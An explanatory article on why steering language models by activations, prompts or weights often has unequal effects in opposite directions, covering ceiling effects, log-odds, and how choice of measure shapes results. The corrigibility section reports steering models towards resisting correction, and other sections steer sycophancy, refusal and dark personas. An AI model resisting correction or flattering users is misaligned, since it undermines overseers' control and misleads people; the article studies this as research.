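# Why steering a language model's behaviour often works better in one direction than the other

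## What does an asymmetric response to steering look like?

Steering means changing the behaviour of a trained language model by altering its internal activations, prompt or weights. A researcher can steer in opposite directions, for example to make a model flatter users more or less. The effects are often asymmetric. One intervention changes behaviour a lot while its opposite barely changes it, and in some cases both change it in the same direction.

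### Activations and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each one. These numbers are the model's activations. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the total and converts it into logits, one raw score for each token that could come next. It then turns the logits into probabilities.

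Many traits correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of these vectors. The usual way to find such a direction is the difference of means. Take one set of texts that show the trait and another set that do not, record the residual stream at a chosen layer for each text, average each set, and subtract: v = μ₊ − μ₋. The result is a steering vector. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the edit itself as

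h ← h + αv

where h is the residual stream at that layer and α, the steering strength, is a signed number. Positive α pushes towards the trait, negative α pushes away from it, and the size of α is the dose.

This recipe does not favour either sign. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the mean difference, v, is the single fixed shift that moves negative examples to their positive partners with the smallest average squared error. By the same proof, −v is the best shift in the other direction. But the effect of a shift also depends on where the model starts. When Im and Li looked only at test questions on which a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model already favoured the target answer, adding v lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours they tested, by about 7 to 53 points. Over the full set of questions, the same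 vector had outperformed those from three other recipes.

People also steer models in other ways. A prompt cue is a sentence in the prompt that favours one answer, and replacing that answer's name with the rival's gives the opposite push. A projection edit removes or scales the part of h that lies along v, so the size of the change varies from input to input. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on chosen examples, and one can then enlarge, shrink or reverse that change. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts fine-tuning and steering vectors into one formula, in which a multiplier scales a change to a layer's weights or to its bias (the constant the layer adds). A steering vector changes only the bias.

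### Kinds of asymmetry

Let M(α) be some measure of behaviour at strength α, such as the percentage of flattering answers or a judge's score. The baseline is M(0), the measure for the unsteered model, and the response is

R(α) = M(α) − M(0).

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses this difference, where M is the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the competing answer. The response is symmetric when R(−α) = −R(α).

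Steering can be nearly symmetric. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, tested models with matched pairs of prompt cues. DeepSeek V3.2 had a baseline choice rate of 47% on questions about age from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One cue claimed that a helpful assistant would favour old people, and the matching cue made the same claim about people who are not old. The cues moved the rate by 45 percentage points one way and 48 the other.

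In a magnitude asymmetry, the two pushes move behaviour in opposite directions but by unequal amounts. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered models between languages over a range of layers and strengths, and measured the share of outputs that were in the intended language and did not fall into repetition. For Qwen 3.5-9B, the share was 0.825 from Chinese to English and 0.066 from English to Chinese. Steering towards English worked better in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction was consistently better. These comparisons are between pushes from two starting points, such as a model writing Chinese and a model writing English, rather than between R(α) and R(−α) from one baseline.

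In a sign asymmetry, pushing in one direction has no effect or the wrong effect, so reversing α does not reverse the response. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that some positive pushes on the small model Gemma-2-2B raised its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Reversing the direction turned some of these gains into losses, as expected, but in other cases the gain just disappeared.

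Opposite pushes can also move behaviour the same way. Blandfort and colleagues gave DeepSeek a choice between saving five young people and saving six old people, and by default it saved the larger, older group. It saved the young in five of eight trials with a cue favouring the young, and in six of eight with a cue favouring the old. Eight trials are weak evidence by themselves, but across all their life-saving dilemmas, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects were backfires, meaning that behaviour moved in the opposite direction to the cue.

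A vector that has the reverse of its intended effect in both directions is not asymmetric in this sense, because R(−α) can still equal −R(α). *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions that line up with a concept but suppress it when added and promote it when subtracted. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found something similar for single inputs: in several of their 40 datasets, steering had the reverse of its intended effect on almost half the questions. If a vector is backwards on every input, swapping the labels on its two ends fixes it, but relabelling doesn't help when both signs shift behaviour the same way.

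### Odd and even parts

Any response splits exactly into an odd part, which reverses when α does, and an even part, which is the same for both signs:

odd part: O = [R(α) − R(−α)]/2

even part: E = [R(α) + R(−α)]/2

Suppose +α raises a score by 4 points and −α lowers it by 20. The odd part of the response is (4 + 20)/2 = 12, a 12-point change that reverses with the sign of α. The even part is (4 − 20)/2 = −8, an 8-point loss that occurs with either sign. For the DeepSeek cues on BBQ, the odd part is 46.5 points and the even part only 1.5.

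The relative sizes of the even and odd parts determine the kind of asymmetry, because R(α) × R(−α) = E² − O². When the odd part is larger, the two pushes move behaviour in opposite directions. When the parts are equal in size, one push has no effect, and when the even part is larger, both pushes move behaviour the same way. For a smooth response, the odd part normally starts out proportional to α and the even part to α², so small doses tend to look symmetric and the asymmetry appears as the dose grows.

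Some common summaries of steering discard the even part. Tan and colleagues define steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores at seven strengths, evenly spaced from −1.5 to +1.5. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the even part cancels out, and changes of +4 and −20 at a pair of opposite strengths add as much to the slope as changes of +12 and −12. Im and Li score free-form answers by subtracting the rating at −1 from the rating at +1, which gives twice the odd part and also discards the even part. Blandfort and colleagues instead measure how far each cue shifts the choice in its intended direction and subtract one shift from the other, which gives twice the even part and discards the odd part.

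Other measures have an almost entirely even response. One is cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified transformer, that a small push raises cross-entropy in proportion to α², with no linear term. They found the same U-shaped curve in real models on a million tokens of web text. Xu and colleagues found that the chance of a coherent, on-task answer is highest near zero strength and falls on both sides. The damage need not be equal on the two sides. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), coherence broke down at smaller doses, and more steeply, when a persona was amplified than when it was suppressed. This kind of damage adds an even part to any score that mixes the trait with the quality of the writing.

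The split describes an asymmetry without identifying its cause. The −8 in the worked example could come from general damage to the output. It could just as well arise because the model started at 96 on a 100-point scale and could gain only 4 points, when it would have gained 20 on a longer scale.

### Probability and log-odds

The choice of scale matters enough that one alternative to plain percentages needs introducing now. If p is the probability that the model shows the trait, the log-odds are

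x = ln[p/(1 − p)].

A probability of 0.1 corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2, 0.5 to 0, 0.9 to about 2.2, and 0.99 to about 4.6. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts them back into a probability, and its graph is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. When a model chooses between two answer tokens, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits, which is what Tan and colleagues measured.

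Log-odds are a useful scale for steering because, over a moderate range, they change nearly linearly with steering strength. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards personas such as psychopathy and narcissism. The log-odds of an answer in character rose roughly linearly with the steering strength α, so the probability followed a logistic curve. This held for α between −3 and 3 for the three "dark triad" personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for two versions of moral nihilism. Where the relationship is linear, steering equally hard in either direction shifts the log-odds by the same amount, but it shifts the probability by different amounts unless the baseline is exactly 50%.

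### Three candidate explanations

One explanation is that the unsteered model already scores near one end of the scale, which leaves the test little room to record a change in that direction. If so, the asymmetry should shrink on questions where the unsteered model scores near the middle, and reverse on questions where it scores near the opposite end. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), a study of how models give in to their peers' answers, had this problem when positive steering raised accuracy to 100% in both of the conditions it was comparing. The paper draws no conclusion from that comparison.

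The asymmetry could also come from the measure, the way a researcher turns outputs into a number. If so, rescoring the same runs, either in log-odds instead of probability or with the trait scored separately from coherence, should change the size of the asymmetry or remove it. This explanation overlaps with the baseline one, since a ceiling is a property of the scale, but a measure can distort a response from any starting point.

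The cause may also lie in the network. As steering gets stronger, later layers may pass on a smaller share of its effect, and this may start at a lower strength in one direction than in the other. If so, the asymmetry should remain when the questions or the scale change, and it should be visible in the later layers' activations before anyone scores an answer. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation. They found that the log-odds of a preferred answer rise linearly at small steering strengths and then flatten, and because log-odds have no upper limit, the scale can't account for the flattening. All of these explanations may contribute to a single asymmetric result.

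The network can treat opposite pushes differently because equal α guarantees equal displacement only at the site of the edit. There, +αv and −αv have the same length. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the logits after steering, in slightly different notation, as

y(α) = LN(h + αv + r(α))Wᵀ

where LN is a normalisation step that rescales the vector, W converts it into logits, and r(α) gathers what the later layers contribute once the push has gone in. Nothing forces those contributions to change by equal and opposite amounts when α changes sign, and h + αv and h − αv usually differ in length, so the normalisation rescales them differently too.

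In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared two edits to the activation vector in Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers. One rotated the vector and the other changed its length, and each displaced it by 5.0 units. By the final layer, the displacement had grown to 123.8 units for the rotation and 38.9 for the change in length. The researchers repeated the edits at every layer from the eighth to the fifteenth, and most of the proportional gap had appeared by the fifteenth. Rotating a vector and changing its length also differ from adding v and subtracting it. Even so, the result shows that edits of equal size don't always stay equal.

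A push can change direction as well as size as it passes through the network. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that the shift caused by an early steering vector soon becomes nearly perpendicular to the vectors that steer later layers. Later layers may also cancel a push. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token, and found that deeper layers largely corrected disturbances introduced at layer 6, except the most extreme ones.

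## What happens when the behaviour is already near its maximum or minimum?

If a model already shows a trait 95% of the time, steering can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points but can lower it by up to 95. The model would therefore respond unequally to steering in opposite directions, even if the network transmitted both changes without distortion.

### The arithmetic of a ceiling

Let b be the log-odds of the trait in the unsteered model, and k the log-odds that one unit of steering adds. Then

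p(α) = σ(b + kα)

where σ is the logistic function. Bigelow and colleagues derived an equation of this form by treating steering as a change in the model's prior belief about which persona applies. If the network represents the persona as a direction, a shift along that direction adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt. The fitted equation's predictions for data held out of the fit correlated with the measured probabilities at r = 0.98. They fitted averages over many questions, which matters below.

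The slope of the curve is

dp/dα = k·p(1 − p).

With k = 1, the slope p(1 − p) is 25 percentage points per unit of steering at a baseline of 50%, 4.75 points at 95% and about 1 point at 99%. The slope at the baseline is the same in both directions, so a tiny push has a nearly symmetric effect even at 95%. Larger pushes from 95% have asymmetric effects because the slope shrinks towards zero as p rises but grows as p falls, until p reaches 50%.

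For a baseline of 95% (log-odds of 2.94) and k = 1, the formula gives:

| Size of push | Rate after +α | Gain (points) | Rate after −α | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 3.1 | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 4.3 | 72.0% | 23.0 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 4.7 | 48.6% | 46.4 |

At a strength of 3, the odd part of the response is 25.6 points and the even part is −20.8 points, even though the push has no even part in log-odds. For a baseline of 5%, the table is the same but with gains and losses swapped.

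The formula also limits how lopsided the result can be. Writing s for kα and p for the baseline,

loss/gain = (1 − p + p·eˢ) / (p + (1 − p)·eˢ).

At a baseline of 95%, the ratio of loss to gain is 2.4 for the smallest push in the table and 9.8 for the largest. As the push grows, the ratio approaches p/(1 − p), which is 19 at this baseline, but never exceeds it. If the measured loss is 40 times the gain, a single logistic curve can't be the whole explanation.

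But a test contains many questions, and an average of 95% can come from questions with very different baselines. Suppose the model shows the trait 99.9% of the time on 95 questions and 0.1% of the time on the other five. The average is still about 95%, but a push of −3 lowers it by only 1.8 points, compared with 46.4 if every question had a 95% baseline, because hardly any question is near the steep part of its curve. Mixed baselines can also break the limit of 19. The average baseline therefore shows how much room there is for change, but not how far a given push will move the average.

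Bigelow and colleagues came close to testing the baseline effect directly. They raised the baseline by putting up to 128 examples of a persona into the prompt, and steered the same model with the same vectors each time. With few examples, steering changed the probability of an in-character answer as usual, but with many, the probability stayed near its maximum at every steering strength, including negative ones. A model with a high enough baseline therefore looks unsteerable in both directions. The formula predicts this too, since a push of −3 in log-odds lowers a baseline of 99.99% only to 99.8%.

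### Smooth limits, clipping and small samples

A logistic curve never quite reaches 100%, so each further unit of steering still raises the probability a little. A researcher who reads that probability from the logits can convert it to log-odds and recover the full effect of the steering.

Hard clipping destroys information about differences beyond the limit of a scale. A judge who has given a flattering answer ten out of ten has no higher mark for a more flattering one, and a player in a money game who gives away $0 can't give less. A clipped score may respond fully until it reaches the limit, but it stops there, and rescaling can't recover the lost differences. Recording only the model's preferred answer also clips the result on each question. If the target answer leads by two logits, adding one logit to its lead or removing one doesn't change the recorded answer, but removing three does.

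A score of 100% can also occur by chance. If the true rate is 95%, twelve independent answers will all show the trait 54% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper on error bars for tests of language models, point out that the usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N), is zero when all N answers agree, which wrongly suggests certainty. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard formula that is more reliable near 0% and 100%. For twelve out of twelve, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 76% to 100%. For 200 out of 200, it still starts at 98.1%, which is more than five units of log-odds below 99.99%. Collecting more answers reduces this kind of uncertainty but doesn't correct a clipped score.

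The peer-conformity study *One Axis, No Brake* tested whether steering could stop a model from abandoning right answers while still letting it correct wrong ones. The model answered a multiple-choice question, saw a summary of peers who disagreed, and answered again. For Qwen2.5-32B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, final accuracy with positive steering at a strength of 1 or more was 100%, both on questions the model had first got right and on those it had first got wrong. This means it abandoned none of its right answers and all of its wrong ones. Further steering could not widen the difference between those two rates, whatever it did inside the model, because they were already at 0% and 100%.

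### A ceiling with numbers on both sides

The same study contains a better test of the logistic formula, using the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on school science questions. Without steering, the model abandoned 96% of its right answers when peers disagreed. The steering vector pointed towards trusting its own answer, so negative α should make it abandon more right answers and positive α fewer. The table compares the measured changes, in percentage points, with a logistic curve whose slope k has a magnitude of 1.1, estimated from the two smaller losses.

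| Size of push | Measured gain | Logistic gain | Measured loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 23.6 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 63.1 | 73.2 |

A perfectly symmetric push from this baseline would produce most of the asymmetry. At a strength of 1, the loss exceeds the gain by 5.7 points, compared with the 4.5 predicted by the formula. At a strength of 2, the loss exceeds the gain by 21.5 points, compared with a predicted 19.8.

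The rest of the asymmetry is harder to interpret. The gains stop at about 2 points, although 4 were possible, and at the largest steering strength the loss is 37 times the gain, above the limit of 24 that a 96% baseline sets for a single curve. Saturation in the network would have this effect, but so would a few questions on which the model never abandons its right answer. With the measured gains, the model still keeps about 2% of its right answers, which is around a dozen in this experiment.

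The ceiling also weakens one of the paper's checks, a pre-registered test of whether harmful and beneficial revision rates changed by the same amount, to within 5 points. Qwen2.5-3B passed for α from −4 to +0.5. But the baselines were 96% and 98%, so negative steering could raise the two rates by at most 4 and 2 points, and the changes could hardly have differed by more than 5 points. The paper's later comparison on TruthfulQA is more convincing because Llama-3.1-8B's beneficial rate started with more room to move, and the two rates still moved together for α between −2 and +1.

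### Corrigibility

A corrigible model accepts correction, including changes to its goals. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector for this trait from 800 pairs of answers and tested it on 200 more. They steered three chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters at strengths from −2 to +2. The models moved strongly towards incorrigibility but less towards corrigibility. The researchers attribute this to the models already being highly corrigible without steering, especially the two larger ones, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. For the rest of their experiments, they reversed the dataset's labels so that positive steering pushed the models towards incorrigibility, where the effect was strong.

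The baseline explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers' standard measure is the difference between the logits of the two answers, averaged over the test questions. That difference has no maximum, so a high starting value doesn't by itself make an upward push look smaller. They also measured the share of questions on which the model chose the target answer, which can't exceed 100%. If the asymmetry is as strong in the logits as in that share, the cause is more likely to be inside the network. Training may have raised corrigibility to a level where later layers respond less to further increases. A high baseline doesn't rule out this kind of internal saturation, since the two can easily occur together.

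### Ducks and rabbits

The duck-rabbit is a drawing that can be seen as either animal. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) gave twelve versions of it to LLaVA-1.6-7B, a model that describes images. The model's captions called 11 of the 12 (91.7%) a duck. Agate then steered the part of the model that processes images, using vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. One vector averaged fifteen features that respond to ducks, and another averaged fifteen that respond to rabbits.

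Steering towards duck left the rate of duck captions at 11 of 12 at all six strengths, from 0.5 to 16. Steering towards rabbit produced two rabbit captions at the weakest strengths and four of 12 at the strongest. Agate describes the duck direction as already at its behavioural ceiling, which fits the results, since at most one more caption could have changed to duck. The experiment is weaker evidence about the size of the asymmetry, because it has only one caption per picture at each strength. The duck and rabbit vectors were also separately defined rather than being v and −v, so they may not have been equally strong.

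The duck vector seems to have had some effect on the text. Agate used a ratio based on perplexity to measure how improbable each steered caption was under a language model, relative to the unsteered caption. The ratio should be near 1 if steering leaves the text as natural as before. It rose to 1.33 at a strength of 8 and 1.75 at 16 when steering towards duck, while the count of ducks stayed the same. The ratio is noisy with twelve captions (towards rabbit, it was 1.44 at 8 and 1.06 at 16), but 1.75 is the largest value in the experiment.

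Seven other drawings could be seen as either a young or an old woman, and the model's unsteered captions never said which. Neither vector made the model write "young" or "old" at any strength, although the wording did change, and at the highest strength the captions focused on an exaggerated eyelash and a large, flowing hair accessory. Both answers were at their floor because captions that committed to neither were much more likely. With only seven drawings, however, a count of zero is still compatible with a true rate as high as 35%.

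The other set was ten pictures with a face hidden in the background. The unsteered model described the face in 30% of them and the background in 50%. Steering towards the face raised the share of captions describing it to 60%, but steering towards the background never raised that share above 50%, although it had room to rise. A rise of three captions out of ten is weak evidence, but the example shows that a flat response can be attributed to a ceiling only if the baseline was already high. Blandfort and colleagues also found significant asymmetry in roughly 40% of cases with a neutral baseline.

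### A floor that explains only part of the result

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered Qwen 2.5-7B along an altruism vector while it played economic games. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. The unsteered model gave $15 on average. Steering at a strength of +3 raised this to as much as $55. Negative steering had weaker and more variable effects. A floor at $0 would produce this pattern, because negative steering could lower the average gift by at most $15, while positive steering raised it by up to $40.

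The researchers offer two explanations. The model may be self-interested by default, or altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. Prompts that encouraged selfishness produced much the same altruism ratings, and much the same activations along the vector, as no such prompt, which supports the first explanation. But negative steering made offers slightly more selfish only down to a strength of −2. Beyond that, offers in the Dictator Game and in a similar bargaining game rose again. Being near the minimum could explain why offers stopped falling, but not why they rose, so the reversal must have another cause. Altruism and selfishness may not be opposites in the model, or the steering may have damaged the output generally, as the researchers saw at large strengths in both directions.

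The direction in which steering appears to work better can depend on which word one counts in the answers. In the Dictator Game, the word "utility" appeared 0.2 times per answer without steering, 1.5 times at α = −3 and 0.02 times at α = +3. The word "kind" appeared 0.02 times per answer without steering, 1.1 times at +3 and never at −3. Both words were already rare without steering, so their counts were near the floor of zero and had much more room to rise than to fall. The vector therefore appears to work mainly when subtracted if one counts "utility", but only when added if one counts "kind".

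### An audit of 53 traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, looked at the relation between baseline and response across many traits at once. They made persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, and applied them to Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b at strengths up to 2.5. Another copy of gpt-oss-20b rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. They sorted the traits with two thresholds:

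- A trait is "natural" if the baseline is at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- It is "steerable" if the baseline is below 70 and steering adds at least 10.
- It is "intractable" if the baseline is below 70 and steering adds no more than 10, or if the usual method can't produce a usable vector.

Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and 1 intractable one, while gpt-oss-20b had 18, 29 and 5. The gpt-oss-20b counts leave out "evil" because the model refused to write the examples needed to build a vector for it. All nine traits about carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Hyperbole had the largest gain in both, 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b.

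A trait is labelled "natural" partly because its baseline is high, so the label alone can't show that high baselines cause small gains. The rarity of exceptions is more informative. A trait with a baseline above 70 could still have gained more than 10 points, since up to 30 were available. Among the traits the researchers classed as natural in a screen based only on baseline, only optimism in gpt-oss-20b did, rising 10.3 points from 76.0. Moving the baseline threshold to 65 or 75 changed no labels, but moving the gain threshold to 5 or 15 changed up to ten per model.

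Even so, a ceiling doesn't explain the results for every natural trait. It can reduce a gain to zero but can't make it negative, and in gpt-oss-20b steering towards humour lowered the humour score by 27 points on average. Steering towards emotional containment, a therapist's capacity to absorb a client's feelings, lowered that score by 15. Some of these vectors were weakening the trait they were meant to strengthen, or damaging the text.

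Zeng and colleagues' audit also didn't systematically test negative strengths. A natural trait is therefore one that is hard to increase, and whether it is easy to decrease remains open. Decreases are more worrying than increases for traits that training has made into defaults. In a set of 17 traits for clinicians, the same six were natural in both models, including empathy and trustworthiness, and all six were among the seven that a psychologist had marked as desirable.

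High baselines also make it harder to compare steering methods. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports gains of 1% to 37% on tests where the unsteered model already scored 60 to 68, and gains of several hundred percent on a dataset of emotions. These gains are percentages of the starting score, so on a scale that ends at 100, a model that starts at 60 can improve by at most 67%.

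### Detecting a push that the score does not show

If steering upward barely changes the rate of a behaviour, it may have had no effect inside the model, or it may have had its full effect when the rate was already near its maximum. Under the logistic formula, adding a prompt that opposes the behaviour should distinguish the two cases. For example, steering the model with a 95% baseline by +3 in log-odds raises its rate to 99.7%. A prompt that lowers the log-odds by 3 would reduce the rate to 48.6% without steering, but with steering the two effects cancel and the rate is 95%. The same steering therefore adds 4.7 percentage points without the prompt and 46.4 with it.

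This works only if steering and prompts add up in log-odds, and Bigelow and colleagues found that they do over a moderate range. Most of the personas they studied were ones the model rarely adopts by default, so these results are for behaviour near its minimum, where negative steering has little visible effect at first. When they added examples of the persona to the prompt until the model adopted it, negative steering increased the number of examples needed and positive steering reduced it. Their formula predicted these crossover points with a correlation of 0.97.

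The additivity broke down at very large steering strengths, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. A researcher who sees a flat line therefore still has to check whether the behaviour is already near its maximum or steering isn't working. They can do this by reading the logits, adding an opposing prompt or choosing questions on which the model starts lower.

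## How much of the asymmetry depends on the measure?

A ceiling is only one way a measure can make equally strong steering in two directions appear to have unequal effects. Researchers score steering in many ways, and the same run can show steering working better in one direction by one measure and in the opposite direction by another.

| Measure | What it records | What can distort a comparison |
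|---|---|---|
| Probability | The chance of an answer, read from the model's output | Changes near 0% and 100% look small |
| Log-odds | The same chance on a scale without limits | Changes near 0% and 100% look large |
| Logit difference | The log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities | All other answers drop out |
| Sampled rate | The share of repeated answers that show the trait | Chance, especially near 0% and 100% |
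| Judge score | Another model's rating, often from 0 to 100 | Clipping, and steps of unequal meaning |
| Questionnaire score | The model's average rating of statements about itself | A tendency to agree with any statement |
| Success rate | The share of outputs that reach a target | The starting point drops out |

### One experiment, several verdicts

In *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics*, Jemley (2026) built a small language model of about 30 million parameters with a control signal that feeds into its middle layers. Jemley trained those layers so that the model completes "The movie was..." with "good" when the signal is +1 and "bad" when it is −1. With the signal at 0, the model already strongly favoured "good".

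| Control signal | Probability of "good" | Probability of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 98.0% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 91.4% | 3.3% |
| −1 | 0.2% | 88.1% |

The paper gives the accuracy as 98% for positive control and 88% for negative control, so positive control appears to work better. But positive control raised the probability of its target word by only 6.6 percentage points, while negative control raised the probability of its own target by about 85. Jemley makes the same point, describing positive control as working with the model's existing bias and negative control as working against it. Other measures calculated from the same six probabilities give other answers:

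| Measure | Positive control | Negative control |
|---|---|---|
| Final probability of the target word | 98.0% | 88.1% |
| Rise in that probability | 6.6 points | 84.8 points |
| Rise as a share of the room available | 77% | 88% |
| Change in the log-odds of "good" | 1.5 | 8.6 |
| Change in the log-odds of "bad" | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Change in the logit difference | 2.9 | 9.4 |
| Final ratio of target word to rival word | 490 to 1 | 440 to 1 |

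Negative control produces the larger change on every measure, but by factors from 1.1 to 13, so the direction of the asymmetry is much better established than its size. The final ratios are nearly equal, and the gap in accuracy comes from the probability that goes to words other than "good" and "bad", which is almost 12% under negative control and less than 2% under positive control. A completion such as "terrible" would count as a failure of negative control, although it is just as negative as "bad".

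This example clearly shows that measures can disagree, but it is weak evidence about steering in general. The percentages are probabilities of single words after one prompt, not success rates over many trials. Jemley also trained the model to reach a target at each end, so +1 and −1 aren't equal pushes the way +αv and −αv are. With that training, one would expect the longer distance to be on the side further from the baseline.

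### What a change of scale can alter

Converting a probability into log-odds stretches the scale but keeps the values in order. The same is true of any increasing function. For a single question, then, an increase on one such scale is an increase on all of them, and a push that backfires does so on all of them. The sizes of the changes have no such protection. In these examples, the baseline is always 90%:

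| Rate after +α | Rate after −α | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.2% | 70% | +7.2 and −20 | +1.35 and −1.35 |
| 99% | 81% | +9 and −9 | +2.40 and −0.75 |
| 99% | 70% | +9 and −20 | +2.40 and −1.35 |

Switching from percentage points to log-odds removes the asymmetry in the top row, creates one in the middle row and reverses it in the bottom row. The switch also reverses the slight asymmetry in Blandfort and colleagues' result for the DeepSeek cues on BBQ. The upward move was larger in percentage points, but the downward move, which took the rate to 2%, was larger in log-odds (3.8 against 3.1).

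If steering by +α and −α moves the score on one question in opposite directions, we can always rescale the scores, without changing their order, so that the two shifts are equal. A claim that one direction has a larger effect therefore needs either a good reason for the scale or a scale that has to fit many doses and questions at once, as dose-response curves and item response theory require.

The same problem affects activation patching, a method that copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which parts matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used a ratio to measure how far the last token of a sentence's subject stood out in GPT-2 XL. In one set-up, the ratio was 1.74 using probability but 0.77 using logit difference.

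Some researchers try to correct for a ceiling by dividing each change by the room available. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of how cues in a prompt sway AI judges, does this for judges that mark types of failure as present or absent. It expresses the shift as a percentage of the failure types that the judge left unmarked without the cue. This makes datasets with different baselines easier to compare, but it can overcorrect a comparison between opposite pushes. For a 95% baseline and a push of 3 in log-odds, steering upward uses 95% of the available room and steering downward uses 49%. The two pushes are equal in log-odds, but the downward one looks ten times as strong in percentage points, and the upward one looks twice as strong after the correction.

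### Averages over questions

The measured asymmetry also depends on whether one converts each question's probability to log-odds before averaging, or averages the probabilities and then converts the result. Suppose two questions have baselines of 50% and 99%, and steering adds or subtracts 2 in log-odds on each. The average probability starts at 74.5%, rises by 19.5 points with +α and falls by 22.0 with −α, so the negative push looks stronger. Converting these averages to log-odds gives a rise of 1.67 and a fall of 0.97, so the positive push looks stronger. Of the three measures, only the average of the two questions' own log-odds changes equally in both directions, by 2.

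Blandfort and colleagues calculate log-odds from choice rates averaged over dilemmas with different group sizes. A model may be nearly certain when ten people are weighed against one and undecided when the groups are equal, so averaging over such cases could contribute to the asymmetry scores.

Even the direction of an average effect can depend on the scale. If steering lowers one question from 50% to 40% and raises another from 99% to 99.9%, the average probability falls by 4.6 points while the average log-odds rise by 0.95. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* partly avoids this problem by reporting the share of questions that steering moves the wrong way as well as the average change in logit difference. That share is the same on every increasing scale.

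### Multiple choice and free text

A forced choice can hide a gradual change until it crosses a threshold. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. As they varied the steering strength, the selection changed in unevenly spaced steps. If the nearest thresholds were at +0.1 and −0.3, for example, steering by 0.2 would appear to work only in the positive direction. The same vectors had little visible effect on free text, although the researchers judged this by reading the outputs, without scoring them numerically.

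Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared the two formats more systematically in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose steering strengths by their effect on the probability of one of two answers, while limiting the damage to general ability to 3 percentage points. Of the 55 settings chosen this way, 48 had a statistically clear effect in the intended direction on new two-choice questions. A language model then rated free-text answers to 24 prompts per behaviour, without knowing which answers came from steered models. The average ratings, from 0 to 4, were:

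| Behaviour | Negative steering | Baseline | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, moved in the intended direction with both signs. Refusal fell and hallucination rose with either sign, so for these two behaviours the even part of the response was larger than the odd part. Raj set the strength separately for each direction, so the larger fall in sycophancy could reflect a greater strength. But unequal strengths alone wouldn't make both signs move a score the same way. The changes in refusal and hallucination are small, and nobody checked this judge against human raters.

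In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 chat models and found that multiple-choice and free-text measures disagreed. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but did not increase refusal in free text. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice measure by 0.48 but raised the free-text rating by 1.11. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.93 with human ratings on 180 answers.

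These reversals are consistent with the rule that an increasing scale preserves direction. The rule applies to different descriptions of the same output, such as probability and log-odds. Choosing an answer and writing one are different behaviours, so no conversion between scales can reconcile them.

### Personality tests that disagree

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) steered models towards and away from the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It measured each trait with a multiple-choice questionnaire, GPT-4o's ratings (from 1 to 5) of open-ended answers to everyday situations, and a classifier that infers personality from writing style.

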